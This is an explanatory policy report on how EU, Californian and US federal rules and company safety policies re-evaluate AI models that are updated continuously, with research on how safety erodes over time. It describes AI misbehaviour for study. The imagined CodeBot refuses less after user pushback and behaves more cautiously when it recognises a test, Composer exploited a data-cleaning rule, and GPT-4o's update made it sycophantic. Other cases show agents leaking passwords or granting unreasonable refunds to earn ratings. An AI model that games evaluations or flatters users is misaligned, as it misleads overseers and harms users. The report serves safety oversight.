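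Some of this computation may enter the total later. If a developer trains the model on an agent's stored records, the training counts, and the computation that produced the records may also count under the rule on private synthetic data. That computation can go uncounted for a year while the agent uses the records as text, then count once the developer trains the model on them, even though the system's abilities might barely change.

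The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, regardless of its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. In principle, this could cover a model that has improved far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

But designation works only if somebody notices the improvement. The Commission also does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep getting better. A system that slowly reaches a dangerous level of ability might therefore escape designation if the leading models have moved further ahead by then. The internal note from February 2026 also listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the Commission's lower priorities.

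A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can get an exemption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk, but must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. The Commission strongly advises developers seeking an exemption to describe the tools they expect the model to use and how much text it can take in at once. A major change in either could therefore require a new notification even if the exempted model's weights stayed the same.

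## When a changed model counts as a new one

A model crosses a compute threshold only once. After that, the rules that matter most for a constantly revised model are those that apply when its developer releases it or changes it substantially. These rules need a way to distinguish a new model from a revised one. Developers usually mark the difference by announcing a new name on a particular day, but a model that changes every few hours has no such launch date.

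### One model from pre-training to retirement

The EU treats everything a developer does to its model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so that developer's later training never produces a new model. The European Commission chose this broad reading because developers compress, merge and distil their models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to separate one model from the next.

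A new name therefore makes no legal difference. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, the two are a single model on this reading, despite o1's much higher scores in science and mathematics. To create a new model, OpenAI would have to do another large pre-training run.

The AI Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, which can happen only once per model. If safety duties applied only then, a developer could, under this reading, keep improving one model for years without assessing it again. But developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. The Commission expects them to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. They also have to keep the model's technical documentation up to date.

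### Light tests, full reassessments and a six-month limit

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turned this general duty into a procedure. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have an incentive to do so because regulators will presume that a company that follows it is complying with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. When the Code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support, while Meta said it would not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

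The Code sets two levels of testing. At the lighter level, the developer runs quick tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" it chooses. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation the model uses to answer, or what tools and other means of acting the model has. The developer must justify its choices in a document it gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

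How often a continuously updated model gets tested depends heavily on which trigger points the developer selects. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests testing at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools, among other points. In the previous section's example, updates added about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year to an original run of 6 × 10²⁴. Without adjusting for better methods, the total would take three and a half years to double. The trigger for later training could require a test every five hours if each update counts as a phase, or no test at all if the whole loop counts as one phase that never ends. A trigger based on time, such as a weekly test, avoids both problems.

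The second level is a full assessment, which the developer carries out before the model first goes on the market. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It also sends the AI Office a Model Report, in which it explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

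Measure 7.6 of the Code governs when the developer has to update the report and repeat the assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still valid. The duty applies when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. The measure gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
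- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The Code does not specify what a changed model should be compared with. The test is whether the explanation in the last report still holds, so the natural comparison is with the model described in that report. On this reading, a hundred updates that are each too minor to matter can together undermine the explanation as much as one large update. A developer that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would miss the cumulative change.

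If a deliberate change makes a new assessment necessary, the developer has to finish the assessment before the change reaches the market. This rule is clear for one large update. When a hundred small updates add up to a material change, only the update that makes the total material has to wait, and the developer needs to know in advance which one that is. If it finds out afterwards, under the Code it only has to finish the assessment within a reasonable time. A developer that rarely tests its model may therefore get the more lenient deadline, unless the AI Office objects to its trigger points.

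Holding back an update for a full assessment would also disrupt a fast loop. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In those four weeks, a developer that updates its model every five hours would produce about 134 versions. The developer could avoid some of these delays by planning ahead. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, so a developer has room to keep updating its model if it can show that the model would still be acceptably safe with considerably greater abilities. The developer must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

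In addition, there is a fixed time limit. A developer has to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nobody has noticed a material change. There are three exceptions:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is about as safe as a "safe reference model", or safer.

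A developer that updates its model daily could hardly use the first exception. Under the third, it cannot simply compare each checkpoint with the previous day's, because a reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed a full assessment of its own.

The Code also covers improvements that leave the weights unchanged. New tools, extra computation and different uses can all require an updated report, so stored notes that make an agent materially more capable could too. But the Code does not mention stored memory by name, and a developer may know little about the notes its customers' agents keep.

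### "Substantially modified" in California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) relies more on release dates. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model (one above the 10²⁶ threshold) or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

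SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in a published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow its framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if it does not. Frontier developers with less revenue must also publish the basic report for a substantially modified model, but they don't have to explain how they interpret the phrase.

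Large developers have a lot of freedom to choose which earlier version they compare a model with. If a company compares each version with the one just before it, a model that improves a little every day might never count as substantially modified. If it used the last version it reported on instead, it would eventually have to publish again. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares models with the last fully assessed checkpoint, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes a test based on compute added since the last version with a published report, so neither company resets its baseline with every update.

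Leaving the definition to developers has some advantages, since they know how their training works and a fixed legal definition could soon be out of date. Because developers publish their tests, outsiders can also compare them and criticise a weak one. But an analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, so the state may find it hard to challenge a test that is lenient but clearly written. Anthropic used the same phrase in its proposal for a federal transparency law, under which developers would update their published safety documentation if they "substantially modified" a model.

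One duty in SB 53 does not depend on a release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. These confidential summaries could reveal a gradual change in a model that staff use, but only if the developer has assessed it recently, because the duty covers existing assessments and does not require a new one each quarter. The summaries also leave out risks from public use, such as a customer using the model to help develop a weapon.

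### Thirty days before release

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 created a federal process for examining models before release. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order tells the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. According to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model up to 30 days before release. The order says this is voluntary and not a licence.

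It soon became unclear how voluntary the system was. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The public was already using one of them, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the government's action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order effectively made approval before release compulsory.

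The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an updated version of a released model counts as unreleased, or how large a change would make it so. The government can also intervene after release, as it did with Fable 5, but it did so using export controls, which do not provide for regular testing.

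### What a regulator could do with 144 versions

Suppose the developer of a powerful general-purpose model updated it as often as Cursor updates Composer. With one checkpoint every five hours, the number of versions in a 30-day review period would be

(30 × 24) ÷ 5 = 144.

If the developer had to hold every checkpoint for the full 30 days, the loop would largely stop working, because it depends on users' reactions to the current version and they would not see that version for a month. The developer could wait for those reactions before each update, and make about 12 updates a year instead of 1,750. Or it could train new versions on reactions to a month-old version, and lose much of the benefit of on-policy training. A regulator that wanted to permit frequent updates could not review every version in turn.

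A regulator could test a sample of five of the 144 versions, or about one every six days. If a dangerous ability appeared and remained, the next test would have a chance to find it within about six days. Temporary faults would be much easier to miss. The sample would have a 5 in 144 chance, or about 3.5%, of including a fault present in only one version, and about a 17% chance of including one that lasted for five versions, or roughly a day. The developer should not know in advance which versions the regulator will select, because it could take more care with those.

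Sampling works best with quick tests. If a full evaluation takes 20 business days, the developer will have replaced the tested version more than a hundred times before the results arrive. The results would still be informative about later versions, but less so as the changes accumulated. The Commission's AI safety unit also has limited staff to supervise many developers. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended expanding the unit to 100 people.

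The regulator could approve the developer's process for producing updates instead of examining each update. It would review where the training data comes from, what the model is rewarded for, which tests a checkpoint must pass, and how quickly the developer can restore an earlier version. Updates within the approved limits could then go out without further permission, much as some medical device rules allow. Cursor already tests each Composer checkpoint before deploying it, so this approach would fit how such update loops work.

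This approach can fail because a process may look sound on paper and still go wrong. Cursor's rule of discarding examples with invalid tool calls probably looked like ordinary data cleaning until Composer learned to exploit it. An inspector who read a description of the process could easily have approved it. Cursor found its problems by watching what the model did, so a regulator that approves a process would still need to test some of the results.

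The simplest option is to treat only named versions as releases, which matches how companies announce their products. A new name often means that the developer thinks the model has changed significantly. But the developer chooses the name, so this rule would give it a reason to keep the old one. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through five major updates in a year, and also for the version that flattered users excessively. The rule would not have covered any of these changes.

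Approving the process and testing samples without notice would work better together than either alone. The approval would cover all 144 versions, and the tests would show whether the process produces what the regulator expected. A new name could still be a reason for additional review, but the lack of one should not exempt a model.

### One model, updated daily for a year

A hypothetical case illustrates how the three regimes differ. A general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so both the EU's and California's rules cover it from the start. Its developer has annual revenue above $500 million, has signed the EU's Code and takes part in the federal framework. The developer updates the model's weights every day for a year and keeps the same name. No single update makes a noticeable difference, but after a year the model has improved as much as a new generation would.

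| | EU, with the Code | California's SB 53 | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | Full assessment and report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Government access up to 30 days before release |
| Change that requires a new review | One that materially undermines the last report | "Substantial" modification, by the developer's own test | Not public |
| Longest time between reviews of the public version | Six months for the developer's most capable models | No limit | Not public |
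| What the developer has to publish | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk | A report for each new or substantially modified model | Not public |

In the EU, the developer would send updated reports by about the 182nd and 365th versions, or earlier if the accumulated change became material. It would also run lighter tests at its own trigger points. In California, it would publish one report at the start, and the test in its framework would determine whether it ever had to publish another. If its staff used the model, it would also send the state about four confidential summaries on internal use. Under the federal framework, the government would probably see the first version before release, but nobody outside the process can say whether it would see later ones.

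The EU has the strongest rules for this case because its six-month limit applies even if the developer never decides that a change is material. California's advantage is that anyone can read what the developer reports there, whereas CSET criticises the EU's Code for requiring little publication.

The six-month limit is still long for a fast-changing model. A developer that updated every five hours would produce about 876 versions in that time. The limit also covers only a developer's most capable models on the market. If this developer released a stronger model in the fifth month, the older one might no longer be covered, even if millions of people still used it and it was still improving every day. The developer would then have to reassess the older model only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that its last explanation no longer held.

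## How a safety evaluation goes out of date

A model that its developer keeps updating may stay practically the same between full evaluations, or it may learn more about dangerous subjects and refuse fewer dangerous requests. Ordinary use can cause such changes, even without an attacker.

### A coding assistant six months after its tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, CodeBot learns from its users, and its weights change slightly each time somebody accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

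Some users are security researchers, who discuss software vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from these sessions too, and after a few months it has learned more about breaking into computers than it had when evaluators tested it, though nobody set out to teach it this.

Other users object when CodeBot refuses a request. Some explain that they are testing a client's defences, others are annoyed at the delay, and most of them are honest. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give way when they object. Over thousands of sessions it refuses less often, including when a criminal claims to be testing a client's defences.

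Testing CodeBot again might not reveal the change. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions, and CodeBot could learn to be more cautious with those than with everyday requests. If it also trains on the test sessions, it may learn to pass tests without becoming safer. A developer can keep test sessions out of the training data, but CodeBot could still recognise a test.

### Ability and behaviour change separately

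The security researchers changed what CodeBot can do (its capability), while the users who objected to refusals changed what it does when asked (its behaviour). Wilf-Townsend makes the same distinction between a model's capacities and its propensities.

The effects of the two changes multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CodeBot initially agrees to 2% of malicious requests and succeeds at 10% of those, so 0.2% of malicious requests end in harm. If it later agrees to 20% and succeeds at 30% of those, the rate rises to 6%, thirty times as high.

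A test can easily measure a model's abilities and miss whether it refuses harmful requests, or the reverse. If CodeBot has learned more about hacking but still refuses to help with it, a test of its refusals won't detect the new ability. A test of hacking ability that works around the refusals gives the same score whether or not the model would have refused an ordinary user.

Legal rules have the same problem. Compute thresholds stand in for capability, and a model can stop refusing many requests after training so brief that its total compute hardly changes. The EU's Code covers both kinds of change, but the developer has to notice them first.

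### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this effect varies. They fine-tuned each of four small, safety-trained models on several kinds of harmless text, making one pass through each dataset. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how often the model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks.

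| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

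Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before, but the size of the drop is hard to predict. Training on code removed most of one model's refusals but barely changed another's.

The drop in safety did not show up in the models' usefulness. In a separate case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions stayed the same, while its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Even at a thousand words each, those conversations would total only 8 million words, compared with the trillions of fragments of text used in pre-training. A company that did this would fall far below the EU's one-third threshold for downstream modifiers.

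A medical version of a model can evidently be safer than the general version by one test and more dangerous by another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time in its general version and 61.2% in a medical version called UltraMedical. Another medical version of the same model had a rate of 4.8%. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart when controlling a simulated care robot, while three other medical model families had become less safe.

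Behaviours other than refusals can also get worse. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares a Qwen model with its medically fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six measures, which included how it handled contradictory information and how fairly it treated different groups of patients.

Some harmless training does very little damage to a model's safety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. A Llama model scored 1.01 before fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples and 1.00 afterwards. But three models trained to answer harmless requests they had at first refused averaged between 2.08 and 2.82 on the same harmful requests. Refusals of harmful requests weakened most when the training changed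 a model's behaviour a lot and the model could not simply learn a narrow exception.

This result supports the story of CodeBot's refusals, although Wang and colleagues used prepared examples rather than live feedback. It also creates a difficulty for developers, who have good reason to reduce needless refusals. Removing harmful text from the training data would not have prevented the effect, because the data contained none.

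*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training weakens refusals by disrupting the mechanism that directs a model towards a refusal when it produces its answer. Consistent with this, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models that process sound could still detect harmful requests but refused them less. If this holds more widely, much of the loss is a change in how models respond to harmful requests, and they can still recognise them. That may be why the loss is often easy to reverse.

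### Systems that train or reorganise themselves

People usually choose the data for fine-tuning, but they have less opportunity to check data that a system generates for itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several such systems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results. The researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models this way for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests declined gradually as training went on.

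Absolute Zero uses reinforcement learning, which generally causes less forgetting than supervised training but evidently does not always preserve refusals. However, several of the models were base models, which have had little safety training to lose. Better evidence comes from a safety-trained Llama model with 70 billion weights, which also became less safe after learning from planning tasks that a language model had generated. A third system, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped avoiding phishing websites and carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

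A system can start refusing fewer harmful requests even if its weights and memory stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a program rearrange the steps an agent followed when using a Qwen model to write code, keeping whichever arrangement scored best on ordinary programming problems. The winning arrangement had the model write three solutions and then combined them into one answer. With this change, the agent's refusal rate for malicious programming requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step favoured detailed solutions, which could do more damage when the request was for malware.

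### Accumulated memory

Stored notes can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, work on real software problems for three rounds and write down general strategies. They then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The control was the same model with no memory, not one given equally long but unrelated text, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the strategies and how much from the longer input.

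Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Remembering More, Risking More* to isolate the effect of accumulated memory. Counting an agent's mistakes over time is not enough to do this. In one test, an assistant processed 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an executive at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The number of violations grew as the emails became more sensitive, even for an assistant without memory.

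The team therefore kept the test requests fixed. They built up an office assistant's memory from a stream of routine work, saved a copy after every 200 interactions, and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the assistant answered safely without the memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record. For instance, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's file.

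The violation rate generally rose as memory grew. In two simulated workplaces, it reached about 30 to 50% for memory systems that search widely through old records, but stayed at roughly 10 to 20% for one that keeps only recent exchanges. Shuffling the order of the interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored content mattered most. These rates are much higher than an office should expect, because the team selected requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. A random selection of requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

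Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work on a programmer's own computer, using Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each agent had a note describing a routine job, and following the note carelessly could expose passwords. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless records. In all seven combinations of model and agent program, the agents exposed passwords more often as the records grew, and none pointed out the problem. Opus showed the smallest increase and Haiku the largest. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 10% in one program and reached 30% in the other, a difference of only about four of the 20 jobs tested.

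Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and the team tested it every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned that refunds earn good ratings. The test used only ten requests, but it suggests that a gradual trend in past results is a poor guide to when to test next.

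Experience after training can undo habits that training deliberately created. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small Qwen model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool, and kept a record of the outcomes in its input. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, below the 24.8% of a version without the extra training. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. An agent could learn to skip a safety check in the same way if skipping it usually saves time and does no visible harm, although this experiment tested tool use, not a safety rule.

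### What tests and repairs can recover

A developer can catch many of these losses by repeating its old safety tests on each new version, which programmers call regression testing. Any competent refusal test would detect a fall from 78.1% to 13.6%, the largest in Seth and colleagues' table. Smaller or more specialised changes are easier to miss. Their medically trained Llama model refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark but only 22.1% on another.

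In another case, they fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell by only four percentage points, but on questions designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of responses that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The quality of its decisions also improved, so a company that tracked only quality and general refusals would have considered the update an improvement.

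An OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for flattery. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the problem. Testing each change separately would not reveal an effect that comes from combining them.

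But OpenAI also corrected the fault quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A company that makes frequent updates also has the means to make frequent repairs, which a company with one release a year may lack.

Repairing the weights can also be quick. One method Seth and colleagues tested adds a precomputed correction to a model's weights in seconds. It raised the refusal rate of the Llama model trained on mathematics from 77.5% to 96.7%. Another method raised the worst result in the table from 13.6% to 99.1%. Both repaired models refuse well above the original models' rates, and Seth and colleagues warn that their measure alone cannot show whether refusals are appropriate or indiscriminate. Some repairs are clearly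 harmful, and one reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero.

Other methods preserve safety without an obvious drawback. *SafeGene* (2026) adds a reusable set of extra weights after fine-tuning. Across five model families, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%. Adding the weights lowered it to 28.4%, below the original rate, while accuracy on the models' new tasks stayed at about 90%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts the training itself and largely preserved refusals while a model learned mathematics.

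Repairs to self-improving systems have been less successful. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model additional safety training, which raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.8%. Telling the Qwen3-Coder agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that fixed instructions were insufficient for agents whose memories contain misleading or biased material.

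Developers cannot always rely on a separate safety filter to make up for safety a model loses when it is updated. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested guard models, which screen what goes into and comes out of other AI systems. Fine-tuning these guards on harmless instructions raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. An operator who updates the guard along with the main model could weaken both.

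### From small models to the leading ones

Most of the evidence on weight updates comes from models with 2 to 8 billion weights, often from a single training run each. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning. Such variation may help explain why *RefusalGuard* reports substantial damage from training on a set of school mathematics problems, while Seth and colleagues found a loss of only 2.8 points with the same problems and a Llama model of the same size. Many teams have found that harmless training can weaken refusals, but no single percentage from these experiments is a reliable forecast for another model.

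The experiments also leave out precautions that large developers take. Most of the experiments train a model only on the new task, with no further safety training. OpenAI, for example, rewards safety, among other things, when it updates a model, and a bad result in its main safety tests can stop a release. The small experiments are therefore more informative about companies that adapt open models for medicine, law or finance, because those companies often train models the same way.

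The memory experiments are more relevant to leading systems, since several used the strongest models then available and kept the weights fixed, as most deployed agents do. Their main weakness is that researchers wrote or selected cases in which memory was likely to mislead, so they established that the failure happens but did not measure how common it is.

It is also uncertain how small losses of safety add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safe behaviour per update leaves a system about 40% less safe after 50 updates, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. At Cursor's pace, 50 updates would take ten days. This figure is calculated, not measured, and it assumes that every update does damage and that nobody repairs any of it. By contrast, Meta's 15 successive chat models broke their characters' instructions less often by the end of the series.

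There is less evidence for CodeBot's other change, its growing knowledge of hacking. These experiments measured whether systems behave less safely, not whether everyday use teaches them dangerous skills. Everyday use plausibly could, since the model that Thomson Reuters retrained for legal and tax work also improved in areas its team had not targeted. An evaluator who repeats only the refusal tests would check for the better-documented danger and could miss new hacking knowledge.

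## Triggers that respond to accumulated change

A developer that updates a model every few hours cannot run a full safety evaluation on every version, so it needs a rule for deciding when to test again. Some AI companies wrote such rules, known as re-evaluation triggers, into their safety policies before any law required them.

### Triggers that companies have used

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out two stages of testing. A preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. If it was, Anthropic had to carry out a new comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month. Either of two conditions was enough:

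- On automated tests in risky subjects, the model had gained at least as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it could not estimate how much was added by improvements such as better prompts and better software around an agent. The condition therefore also covered gains that leave the weights unchanged.

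A model that improves slowly would reach the six-month trigger before the fourfold one. To quadruple within six months, its effective compute would have to grow by almost 0.8% a day. At 0.1% a day, quadrupling would take 3.8 years.

Google DeepMind had a similar rule in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. To allow for progress between tests, its "early warning" tests had to be easy enough that a model would pass them while still a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a dangerous level. If a model failed them, Google could expect it to stay below that level until the next round of tests.

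Anthropic's policy originally set a three-month interval between evaluations too. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round of evaluations three days late in 2024. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic then doubled the interval because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

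In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both conditions with a schedule of public reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models in public use, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.

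A schedule like this covers gradual change without anyone having to decide when a model is new. However, a report can describe Anthropic's models as they stood 30 days before publication, so the latest report may be about seven months out of date when the next appears. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the added transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic decides what to redact, and its policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

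Other companies combine fixed schedules with judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies, nine of which address when or how often to evaluate. Microsoft runs a light assessment at least every six months to look for gains from fine-tuning and tools. The South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

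Amazon retests a deployed model before any "major" update. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Both rules apply to updates one at a time, so a long series of minor updates could trigger neither.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet EU and Californian requirements, adds a review every six months, when OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, which is slightly looser than the EU's Code, whose exemption is for models that have not changed. Google's current framework checks for a material gain when a post-training run ends. A live update loop has no natural end, so Google would have to choose when to make the comparison.

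### Comparing with a fixed version

Suppose a model's capability grows by 0.1% a day on some agreed scale, and its developer must reassess it after a gain of 5%. If the developer compares each version with the previous day's, it finds a gain of 0.1% every time, and the trigger never fires. If it compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the trigger fires after 49 days, because

1.001⁴⁹ ≈ 1.05.

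A model that improves by 0.1% a day gains 44% in a year (1.001³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.44), but a developer that compared each day's version only with the previous day's would never have to reassess it.

A comparison with last month's version would never fire the trigger either, because the gain over 30 days is 3%. The comparison has to reach back at least 49 days, and the developer could only know that if it already knew how fast the model was improving. The developer doesn't need to know this rate if it uses a fixed reference version. If the model improves twice as fast, the trigger fires in about half the time.

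The reference version should change only after a full assessment. In this example, the developer would set a new reference about seven times a year, after each full assessment. If a quick test could also reset the reference, the developer could run one every month, find a gain of 3%, reset the reference, and never reach the 5% that triggers a full assessment.

Each full assessment also has to check the model against a fixed level of danger, not just against its predecessor. Otherwise, seven successive gains of 5% could each look acceptable and still compound to a total gain of 41%.

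A developer that uses a fixed reference has to keep copies of the old weights and of any stored memory and tools the system includes, so that it can run the old system on new tests.

### How noise hides small changes

No test can reliably measure a gain of 0.1%. A model's score depends partly on which questions the evaluator happens to choose, and the same model may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next.

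Suppose a model answers about half the questions in some subject correctly, then improves by one percentage point. The evaluator gives each version its own random set of *n* questions, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of questions needed for each version is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000.

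The numbers in brackets come from the two error rates, the two factors of 0.5 are the chances of a right and a wrong answer, and 0.01 is the size of the change. The formula divides by the square of the change, so small changes take far more questions to detect. A five-point change takes about 1,600 questions per version, while a change of a tenth of a point takes almost 4 million.

A developer can run 39,000 multiple-choice questions automatically, but it is unlikely to have that many hours-long tasks in which an agent tries to break into a computer, or to find specialists who could grade that many answers about pathogens.

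Evaluators can reduce the number of questions they need. If both versions answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on only 5%, about 3,900 questions are enough. Changes are also easier to detect when the rate is close to zero, as the rate of harmful answers should be. An evaluator can detect a rise from 1% to 2% with about 2,300 questions per version.

These calculations also assume that a suitable test exists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

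Even a thorough investigation can end with a result too close to the threshold to show whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

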